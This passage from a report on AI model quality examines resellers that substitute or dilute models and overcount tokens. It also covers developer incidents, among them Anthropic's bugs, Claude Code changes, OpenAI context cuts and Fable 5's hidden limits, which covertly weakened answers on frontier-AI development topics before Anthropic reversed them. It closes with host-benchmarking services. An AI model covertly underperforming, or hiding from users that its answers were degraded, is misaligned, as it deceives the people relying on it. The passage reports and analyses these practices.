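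Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of service and model. Five flags disappeared and two new ones appeared. The table shows how far some resellers fell below the official endpoint's accuracy in each round.

| Service | Price | Model | First gap (points) | Second gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R20 | Low | Claude Opus 5 | 59 | 58 |
| R11 | Low | Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 28 |
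| R10 | Same as official | Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 20 |
| R08 | Low | GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 1 |
| R12 | Low | Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 21 |
| R02 | Same as official | GPT-6 Astra | −2 | 25 |

Three of the five flags that disappeared were based on gaps of less than nine points, so chance may explain those. Chance is a poor explanation for R02. In the second round, this service sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Dilution with an older model would produce this pattern. Refusals explain the change at R12, which refused 29 of 135 harmless requests. Its gap disappears if refusals don't count as wrong answers.

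A service that the test doesn't flag may still be mixing in answers from a smaller model. Wu and colleagues tested mixtures of real answers from GPT-6 Astra and its small sibling Luna. The test flagged the mixture only 4% of the time when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, and 78% of the time when half did. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers had used the same Luna answers to choose their questions.

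### What customers were billed for

Resellers can also overcharge while serving the right model. For GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues found that eight of their ten services charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. This check relies on each service's own token count. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens for conversations that took 201,000 at OpenAI, but it passed because its bill matched its report. Its answers may have been longer, but a buyer would have to count the tokens to find out.

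Wu and colleagues looked at input tokens, which are easier to check because the buyer writes the input. Five of the 20 resellers they tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint did for identical requests. On one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three resellers reported about 4,400. The resellers reported nearly all the extra tokens as cached (reused from earlier requests), and cached tokens cost less. Either a long system prompt added to every request or a false count would produce this pattern.

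Six services let customers look up their balance, and the deductions at all of them matched the reported usage to the cent. R11 was the only one of the six with a large surplus, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. R11 advertises GPT-6 Astra at 15% of OpenAI's price, but the input for the 36-token question would cost about $0.00092 at R11 and $0.00036 at OpenAI. The customer still saves money because output makes up most of the bill. With an answer of 133 tokens, R11's average, the whole request costs about 27% of OpenAI's price instead of 15%. The surplus matters most to customers who send many short requests and need only short answers.

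### What a flag does and does not show

Changes other than a different model can set off a flag, including added instructions, a length cap, less reasoning or a stricter refusal policy. Instructions alone can have a large effect. In an early version of Wu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 of 40 when instructed to say explicitly when it didn't know an answer.

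Six services were flagged in both rounds, and five of them also had the large surpluses of input tokens. If the surplus is a long hidden prompt, that prompt may be making a genuine model's answers worse. R10, the service with nearly 60,000 extra tokens, gave answers that referred to disabled tools, as if the request had passed through a coding program. Its customers received worse answers than they would have from Anthropic, but that doesn't prove the model was swapped.

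Proof that a model was swapped would not show who swapped it, because an honest reseller may be passing on what its supplier sent. To establish intent, an investigator would need internal records, such as the reseller's routing settings or supplier invoices. A customer who only wants good answers can switch providers on much weaker evidence.

### Why no market-wide rate follows

Field studies report very different rates of substitution, and the lowest comes from the largest sample. BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) covers 171 reseller endpoints over two weeks in April 2026. Ten (5.8%) showed at least one sign of substitution, and 2 of the 149 with enough data did so repeatedly. BazaarLink has a commercial interest in the subject, since it runs a site for testing resellers and links to it from the paper.

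BazaarLink's method also tends to undercount substitutions. It reports one only when independent kinds of evidence agree, and it averaged fewer than four test runs per endpoint, so it may well have missed dilution. It caught 17 of 18 swaps that the company set up itself, but 18 is too small a sample to show how often it misses real ones.

| Source | What the researchers tested | What counted | Result |
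|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Endpoints of nine hosts | Answers differ from Meta's weights | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues (IRIS) | Pairs of hosts | Replies differ from each other | 14 of 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues (shadow APIs) | Endpoints of three resellers | Nearest match is another model | 11 of 24 |
| Lin and colleagues | Services selling GPT-5 | Under 75% of answers recognised as GPT-5 | 4 of 9 |
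| Wu and colleagues | Resellers | Accuracy differs on at least one model | 9 of 20 |
| BazaarLink Research | Reseller endpoints | At least one sign of substitution | 10 of 171 |

These rates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Even within one study, the count depends heavily on the definition. Wu and colleagues would have counted four services instead of nine if they had included only those with a confirmed gap of more than 20 points in both rounds.

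None of the samples represents the market. Zhang and colleagues picked three resellers partly because they were popular with researchers. Wu and colleagues left out services that lacked an English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, which probably excluded many of the sellers that Liu and colleagues found on Taobao and Xianyu. The studies by Lin, Wu and BazaarLink don't name the services they tested, so outsiders can't tell whether the samples overlap. The share of services that cheat also doesn't measure the share of requests affected, because one large reseller that cheats could affect more customers than fifty small ones.

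More traffic data alone wouldn't establish a market-wide rate. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) draws on requests that passed through AI Ping, a Chinese service, in the last quarter of 2025, and several of its authors work for the team behind that service. The paper takes the hosts' model names as given and lists the possibility that they served something else as a threat to its conclusions. To estimate that rate, someone would need a list of sellers weighted by traffic, a random sample from it, and one agreed test repeated over several months.

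### Published research that relied on resellers

Some researchers buy access to AI models through resellers. Among papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL, Zhang and colleagues found 92 whose published code calls a commercial AI model. Of those, 21 (23%) used at least one reseller. They then searched other published code for the same resellers' addresses and arrived at 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the authors worked in places, such as China, where OpenAI and some other developers don't sell access.

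A paper that reports how GPT-5 performed on some task is wrong if another model produced the answers, and neither its authors nor its readers can tell. Zhang and colleagues assume that the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers would need repeating, and estimate the direct cost at between $115,000 and $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. The audit covered three of the 17 resellers and took place in late 2025, after many of the papers had appeared, so it can't show which published results are wrong, or whether any are.

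It is probably too late to find out which models some papers used. Four of the resellers no longer exist, and testing a surviving one now wouldn't reveal which model it served in 2023. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't buy from the developer test a reseller before using it, repeat short checks during the experiment, and publish the endpoint's address, the dates and the raw answers. Later readers could then at least compare those answers with the official model's, if its developer still offers it.

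## Cases in which AI companies weakened their own models

Outside auditors have no reference to compare a developer's official endpoint with, so the evidence about developers comes mostly from their own admissions and from records that users kept. This evidence probably overrepresents innocent cases, because a company has good reason to explain a bug that customers have noticed but little reason to announce a cost-saving change that they haven't noticed.

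### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, users were complaining that ChatGPT had got worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

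Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected within days. All the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that couldn't identify primes would have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it never did. In their view, much of the drop came from a change in which answer GPT-4 tended to guess. The programs failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks too.

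Chen and colleagues then added as many composite numbers as there were primes, and found that accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what a coin toss would score. But the two versions were separate releases that OpenAI had announced, so the study could not have shown secret degradation. It showed that an update can break a customer's software even if the model is no less capable.

Peter Welinder, then a vice-president at OpenAI, denied that GPT-4 had got worse and suggested that heavy users notice flaws they had missed. That explanation is plausible, but it could be given for any complaint, including a correct one.

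### Faults in the summer of 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a router in ChatGPT that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. Many users found GPT-5 disappointing. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the router had been broken for "a chunk of the day" and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Presumably the router had sent hard questions to the quick model. OpenAI adjusted how the router chose and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

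Routing saves money, but this failure was probably not deliberate, since a company is unlikely to degrade its model on purpose on launch day. A router can also make the opposite mistake and send easy questions to the expensive model. Few customers would complain about that, but the provider would notice the higher bills. Even an honest provider may therefore be slower to find faults that lower quality than faults that raise its costs.

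Anthropic's trouble that summer lasted longer. Three faults overlapped in August and early September, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different input length. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and of Sonnet 4 until September 2. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, puts the disruption to the Opus models at 56.5 hours.
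- A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a chip, mishandled the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens. This affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Some users saw stray characters or broken code, according to The Decoder, while others got worse answers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing error from August 5 to September 4 and says it got worse from August 29. Anthropic thanks users in the log for the detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

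The routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, according to the log. That may be true of the whole month, but it understates how many people were affected. Anthropic estimated that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. If the error had instead struck requests independently at the peak rate, a user who sent ten in the peak hour would have had an 83% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. Because of the stickiness, some users got long runs of bad answers while others got none, so two customers could have reached opposite conclusions that week and both been right.

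Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so its scores did not drop. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A company can therefore honestly tell customers that it sees no problem when there is one.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened its models to save computing power. This was reasonable because Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, had acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August. Anthropic denied it, writing, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify a statement about intent, but the details of the faults support this one. Corrupting text is a poor way to save money because customers notice it, and sending short requests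 to servers meant for longer ones has no obvious saving. Anthropic also published code that reproduces the compiler fault, so outsiders could check that part of its account.

The compiler fault was connected with cost, because it occurred in an approximate method of finding the top tokens, which gives up some exactness for speed. Anthropic later switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. An ordinary attempt to make the service faster had lowered its quality, though no one had decided to lower it.

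### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's next case is more useful for judging motive because it includes deliberate changes. Claude Code users complained for about six weeks in March and April 2026 (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, the company blamed three changes to the software around the model.

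| Change | In force | Stated aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster to resume a session | A bug cleared it on every later turn as well |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 to 20 | Less wordy answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

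Anthropic chose to lower the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort, but slightly less intelligent. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the program and let users change the setting back. Most users kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

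Lowering the default effort also reduced the computing used per task, which matters to a company that charges a flat subscription. But Claude Code subscriptions have usage limits, so a subscriber who always reached the limit would have used roughly as much computing either way, and received more answers of lower quality. Anthropic saved mainly on subscribers who stayed below the limit. By April 23 it had given up that saving by returning the default to high for most models and setting it a level above high for the new Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had cut effort mainly to ration computing, it would probably not have raised any default above the old setting.

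The bug in clearing old reasoning did more damage to the sessions it affected. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour, because the session's stored computation had expired by then and the provider would have to process the whole text again. Instead, the program kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program also deleted the reasoning behind the current step. The model had less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

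The change was meant to save computing, but the bug probably increased it, so a company that wanted to save money by degrading its service would not have designed it this way. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the provider could no longer reuse stored work for the text that followed. At the token rates Anthropic used in its June 2026 evaluations, storing a token again costs 12.5 times as much as reading it from the store. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

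The length instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic wanted to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, though it said the wordiness made the model better at hard problems. So the company had some warning that shorter text might mean worse work. It tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss. It found the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only after the complaints, when it ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time.

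Users noticed the decline well before Anthropic could explain it. Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,000 tool calls. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a programmer's blog, outside audits like this forced the company to respond. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Many of its staff used a different build of the program, and two unrelated internal changes hid the reasoning bug from them. The faulty code had also passed human and automated review and several kinds of test.

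*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure reflects one company's own work, but it does compare quality over time. The article also cites the security firm Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These small differences are between models, so they don't show whether Claude Code declined in March.

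Anthropic's first responses made matters worse. According to Nolan, the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some changes for their benefit, and only later published the full account. In it, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is defensible if "models" means the weights, which did not change, and the API was unaffected. But Anthropic had intentionally chosen a default that its own tests showed to be slightly less intelligent, and people who pay for Claude Code buy the program and the model together.

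Limited capacity may still have played a part. Anthropic told Nolan that its infrastructure was "stretched" by demand, especially at peak hours. But it was also rationing openly by tightening usage limits at busy times and testing the removal of Claude Code from the $20 plan on about 2% of new sign-ups. A manager choosing between medium and high effort would have known about the shortage, but the published account doesn't give it as a reason, and no leaked document shows that it was one.

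### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deliberately give some customers weaker answers without telling them when. The policy appeared in the 319-page system card, a document on safety tests and safeguards, released with Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Hidden safeguards would make Fable less effective when a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording.

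According to the card, Anthropic could apply the hidden limits by altering the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations towards or away from some behaviour), or using a small set of retrained weights. For requests about biology or cybersecurity, Fable would instead visibly hand over to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

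An outside audit would have had little chance of finding this. With 0.03% of requests affected, an auditor would have needed about 33,000 randomly chosen requests, even by the simplest formula for audit size and assuming that 30% of the altered answers were recognisable and there were no false alarms. An auditor who suspected the topic could have asked only about that, but would then have needed an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. The people who complained had read about the change in the system card rather than noticed bad answers.

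Objections came within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10 that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguards visible. Wired magazine carried the same statement. According to the post on the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the episode lasted under 48 hours. Under the new policy, Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, while programmers by default get a refusal that states the reason.

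Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reason for keeping the safeguard secret. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and the company could release Fable sooner. This is a coherent engineering argument, but it would also justify hiding any restriction that customers might want to avoid.

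Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company imposed the limits because it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The newsletter Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interpreted the policy as a response to the worry that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still free to use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Either the safety motive or the commercial one could explain the policy, so the policy can't show which weighed more. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that both motives may have played a part and considers either legitimate, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

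Saving money is a poor explanation for the limits, because steering a model takes about as much computing as running it normally, and the limits affected roughly one request in 3,300. The case matters more as proof that a developer can change a model's capabilities while it is running. The revised card confirms that the first version did this to Claude, and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which the released version was meant to avoid. A provider could use the same tools to weaken answers on other topics for other reasons.

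### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

On July 13, OpenAI cut the amount of a conversation that GPT-5.6 Sol could use in the coding tool Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. The higher limit had applied since the preview on June 26, and OpenAI advertised the model with room for 1,050,000 tokens. Codex holds back 5%, so the usable amount fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Vaughan (2026) assembled this timeline in *The 272K Reality* from public bug reports and OpenAI's release notes. Users found the cut by reading the settings that OpenAI's servers sent to their machines. OpenAI said in its July 18 release notes that it had "corrected" the figure to 272,000. In early August, users were still asking for the old limit back.

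When a session reaches the limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version. A lower limit makes this happen sooner and more often, and each time the model may lose a detail it needs. Users would never notice this on a small program, but halfway through a long job they might find that the model had lost the instructions.

Vaughan thinks the reason was billing. Under OpenAI's published prices, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output, so the new limit is where the higher price begins. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show who benefits. Codex subscribers pay a flat fee, and very long conversations are expensive to serve, so OpenAI stood to save money. Sol's size isn't public, but for a 70-billion-weight model like the one described earlier, storing another 95,000 tokens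 of conversation would take about 31 GB of memory. But one of the bug reports Vaughan cites was a complaint that Codex's default settings could push users past the threshold and use up their allowance faster. It has a lower number on the public list than the first complaint about the cut, so it probably came first, and OpenAI may have been responding to it.

A shortage of computing capacity may also explain the lower limit. OpenAI opened Sol to everyone on July 9. One user's daily records show the average time for a full request rising from 17.95 seconds on July 12 to 59.26 seconds on July 19, with the slowest tenth taking more than two and a half minutes. Vaughan attributes both the slowdown and the lower limit to the same shortage. The timing fits, but a lower limit also adds work, because compacting a conversation takes an extra call to the model. Without OpenAI's internal figures, nobody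 can tell whether the change reduced the load on its machines.

Users reported a second change to Sol that month, in which a hidden value that controls reasoning effort apparently dropped from 960 to 128. OpenAI reportedly restored the value and described the change as an experiment. The drop would mean an 87% cut in reasoning if the amount of reasoning were proportional to the value, which the numbers alone don't establish. The motive is also unclear, because a company might test a lower setting if it suspects that the model is overthinking, or if it wants to know how much reasoning it can remove before customers object. This case is the closest to the quiet saving that the theory predicts, but it is also the least well documented.

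### Savings, trade-offs and accidents

Some of the cases are hard to classify as either cheating or honest error. Several changes were meant to improve efficiency and would have been acceptable if they had worked as planned, or if the company had told its customers.

| Change | Would it save computing? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 router failure | Probably, for part of a day | Bug in a system that exists partly to save money |
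| Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 | No clear saving | Accident |
| Claude Code's lower effort | Yes, for subscribers below their limit | Trade-off for speed, perhaps with capacity in mind |
| Claude Code's cleared reasoning | Intended to, but probably did the opposite | Bug in a cost-saving change |
| Claude Code's length instruction | A little | Badly tested attempt to make answers shorter |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | No | Deliberate, for safety and probably competition |
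| Codex's smaller context limit | Probably | Cost or capacity, or protecting users' allowances |
| Sol's lower effort value | Yes, if the reports are right | Unresolved |

Cost or capacity is therefore a credible motive for the changes to Sol and a possible secondary one for Claude Code's lower effort. The same goes for OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026. No one has produced evidence that would settle the matter in any of these cases, such as internal messages in which staff weighed lost quality against money saved. The motive is also hard to judge because less reasoning both gives the customer a faster answer and saves the company money.

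Users' complaints have been more accurate than companies' first reactions suggested. In both of Anthropic's long episodes, users correctly reported that something was wrong while the company's own tests showed nothing. They were less reliable about the cause, and many were sure that Anthropic was running a compressed model. But the confirmed cases don't show how often complaints are correct. People complain about popular models nearly all the time, so complaints will precede almost any fault, and nobody counts the complaints that no fault ever explained. Some Claude Code users kept reporting poor results after the fixes of April 2026. They may have found another problem, or they may have become quicker to blame the tool.

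None of the cases shows secret quantization. The closest is the 2025 compiler fault, which arose partly because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, but it was an accident that affected how tokens were chosen and didn't change the stored weights. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that developers don't quantize in secret. An 8-bit copy would cause few complaints and outside tests would probably miss it, so a company that served one would face little pressure to disclose it. Anthropic's promise never to reduce quality because of demand wouldn't necessarily rule out such a copy if the company believed it was just as good.

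## Public benchmarking and monitoring services

Few customers will run the tests that could reveal a degraded service. A third party can run them once and publish the results, so buyers can compare providers on quality as well as price. Benchmarking firms, model developers, gateways and individual programmers now do this, for different reasons.

### Comparing hosts of the same model

The largest current comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which covers 103 endpoints serving six open-weight models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs a reference copy of each model on its own machines at the developer's recommended precision. It then gives the reference copy and every endpoint the same three tests, which take 4,625 requests per endpoint: 500 tasks that require tool calls (structured instructions to other software), each run three times; 250 hard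 academic questions, each asked ten times; and 25 questions about very long documents, each asked 25 times. An endpoint's score is the average of its three results, each as a percentage of the reference's.

Scores ranged from 67.2 to 104.2, and 24 endpoints scored significantly below the reference. Among 103 faithful endpoints, chance alone would produce two or three such results, so most of the 24 probably have real faults. Ten of the 24 serve GLM-5.3, and their results are somewhat less certain because all 26 of that model's endpoints scored below 100. The reference may have scored high by chance, which would make every host of that model look slightly worse.

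The average score can hide a large loss on one test. One endpoint for GLM-5.3 Flash cut answers off at about 32,000 tokens and got 22.3% of the academic questions right, about 40% of the reference's 55.4%. If the endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its score would be (40 + 100 + 100)/3, or 80. A customer with hard problems would lose more than half the correct answers, while one who only needs tool calls might lose nothing.

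Most of the causes that Artificial Analysis identified were length caps, timeouts and badly formatted tool calls. Two endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash came closer to the hidden cost-cutting that the theory predicts. They produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested setting, and scored about seven points lower on the academic questions. A bug could also cause these differences. All three endpoints that served the model at 4 bits matched the reference.

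Publishing scores has led some hosts to fix faults. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a 30-problem mathematics competition 32 times through each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded median scores ranging from 93.3% at several hosts to 36.7% at CompactifAI, which had advertised that its compressed models kept the original's accuracy. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that old serving software had ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed the fault, and five days later Azure scored 93.3%.

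The table sets those results beside more recent ones from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Host | Mathematics, August 15, 2025 | Mathematics, August 20, 2025 | Accuracy index, autumn 2026 | Cost per benchmark task, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104 | $0.35 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97 | $0.35 |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90 | $0.32 |
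| Together | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81 | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% | 78 | $0.21 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98 | $0.09 |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92 | $0.76 |

The index includes tool calls and long documents, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, a buyer who chose Together over Amazon based on the 2025 scores would have reason to reconsider. Price is also a poor guide to scores. CoreWeave, the cheapest of the 15 hosts at 7 cents per task, scored 100, while Cerebras, the most expensive and the fastest, scored 92.

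The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller comparison, putting 198 graduate-level science questions to several open models four times through each host. *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that the choice of host affects scores more than any other part of getting access to a model, and that hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones. Epoch counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, so a low score may partly reflect an unreliable connection. In one case, Amazon's service didn't receive the right effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three effort levels. OpenRouter donated the credits for the tests on its platform, and Epoch kept editorial control.

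### Developers that check their hosts

When a host runs a model badly, users may blame the developer, so developers have a commercial reason to test hosts. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI does this for its Kimi models. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from its own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests, using the score

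agreement = 2 × requests on which both call a tool / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls).

In November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint for the model K2 0905 called a tool on 1,274 requests and Nebius's on 644. Nebius scored 50.6% for agreement with Moonshot's endpoint, which implies that both called a tool on the same request only about 485 times. Moonshot's endpoint scores about 84% against itself because of random sampling, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%.

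Moonshot also checks whether each call has the required format. Hosts of K2 0905 formatted between 72% and 100% of calls correctly. Four of them scored 72% to 73%, and SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, scored 73.1% in the same test. A fault in shared software explains these similar scores better than four separate decisions to cheat. A host's score for one model is a poor guide to its score for another. On the same day, DeepInfra scored 100% for K2 0905 and 87% for K2 Thinking.

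vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a programmer used the verifier to debug tool calls in vLLM, and advises hosts to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. Those templates come with the model, so part of the problem was in Moonshot's own release.

A host can pass the format check without running the model well. Moonshot advises hosts to use software that forces each tool call into the right format, which would raise the score even for a weaker model. Groq's format score was perfect, but its agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool was only 69.5%.

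Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader set of six tests alongside Kimi K2.6. One test has the model write long mathematical answers to catch cache and quantization faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before launch, and has promised a public leaderboard.

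Moonshot AI pays for the testing and competes with the hosts it rates. Its newsletter about the results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, also directs readers to the company's own service. Moonshot has published half of its 4,000 test requests, so a host that doubts its score can repeat part of the test. But the reference comes from Moonshot's own endpoint, so if Moonshot degraded that endpoint, hosts that serve the model faithfully would look wrong.

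### Gateways that move traffic

A gateway can act on its measurements by sending customers to other hosts. In October 2025, *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) set out OpenRouter's plan to test hosts soon after each model launch, share the results with them privately, remove those outside an acceptable range, and restore them once they had fixed the problem. Clark believed that none of OpenRouter's hosts had ever degraded a model on purpose. OpenRouter knows its hosts well, but it also depends on them, so it has a stake in the question. The operator of a smaller gateway, Glama, wrote in the discussion thread *Kimi vendor verifier* that it had removed all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization", but gave no evidence.

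OpenRouter's current system, described in *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), moves hosts with poor results to the back of the queue for every request that uses tools. OpenRouter measures each host's speed, its scores on two benchmarks, and the share of customers' real requests that produce an invalid tool call. Oliva reports that the system cut the error rate from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. The hosts themselves may not have improved, since OpenRouter was sending more requests to the better ones. But a host with poor results now loses business even if its customers never read a score.

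Oliva argues that differences between hosts peak in a model's first week and then shrink, and that they come more from software that misreads tool calls than from quantization. Artificial Analysis' findings support the claim about causes but fit the claim about timing less well, since 5 of 16 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b were still below the reference more than a year after the model's release.

OpenRouter's benchmark rule may be too lenient with early faults. It sets a fixed threshold two standard deviations below the median score of a model's endpoints during about the first three weeks of testing. If the median is 78% and the standard deviation is 6 points, a host can drop to 66% before losing its place. When testing starts at launch, early faults widen the spread and permanently lower the threshold. The rule also compares hosts with each other rather than with the original weights, so a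 fault that most hosts share, such as the one in Kimi's tool calls, would look normal.

Error rates from real traffic also depend on how many tool calls each request makes, because OpenRouter counts a request as failed if any of its calls is invalid. A host with a 1% error rate per call would fail 1% of requests with one call but about 5% of requests with five. Clark says OpenRouter allows for such differences by comparing the same customer's application across hosts. The check covers only the format of a call, so a weaker model that makes a correctly formatted call to book the wrong flight would pass.

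### Daily trackers and the size of a sample

Trackers test one product repeatedly to see whether it gets worse. Most are small, and small samples can't detect small changes. To tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 77% using separate random questions, the number needed on each side is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The bracketed sum is 0.160 + 0.177 = 0.337, and the squared difference is 0.0009. The tracker therefore needs about 2,900 questions before the suspected change and 2,900 after it.

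Asking the same questions both times helps, because neither period can then draw an easier set by luck. Only questions that the model gets right in one period and wrong in the other affect the comparison. If their share is *c*, the requirement becomes roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *c* / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

If *c*, the share of answers that flip, is 12%, as is typical when a provider compresses a model, 1,050 questions are enough. If *c* is 5%, about 440 are enough. A model that often changes its answers at random has a higher *c* even when nothing is wrong, so testing it takes more questions.

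Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate counts as statistically significant at about 13.8 points for a single day, 4.8 points over 350 tasks, and 2.3 points over 1,400. A true drop would have to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of crossing the daily threshold. The instruction that lowered Claude Code's score by 3% on one of Anthropic's evaluations was in place for only five days, so a tracker of this size would probably have missed it. Testing every day at the 5% level also produces about 18 false alarms a year.

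A provider can introduce and fix a fault before such a tracker has enough data to detect it. In January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team told people discussing Marginlab's figures that Anthropic had introduced a fault on the 26th and removed it on the 28th. The tracker had run at most 150 tasks on the faulty version.

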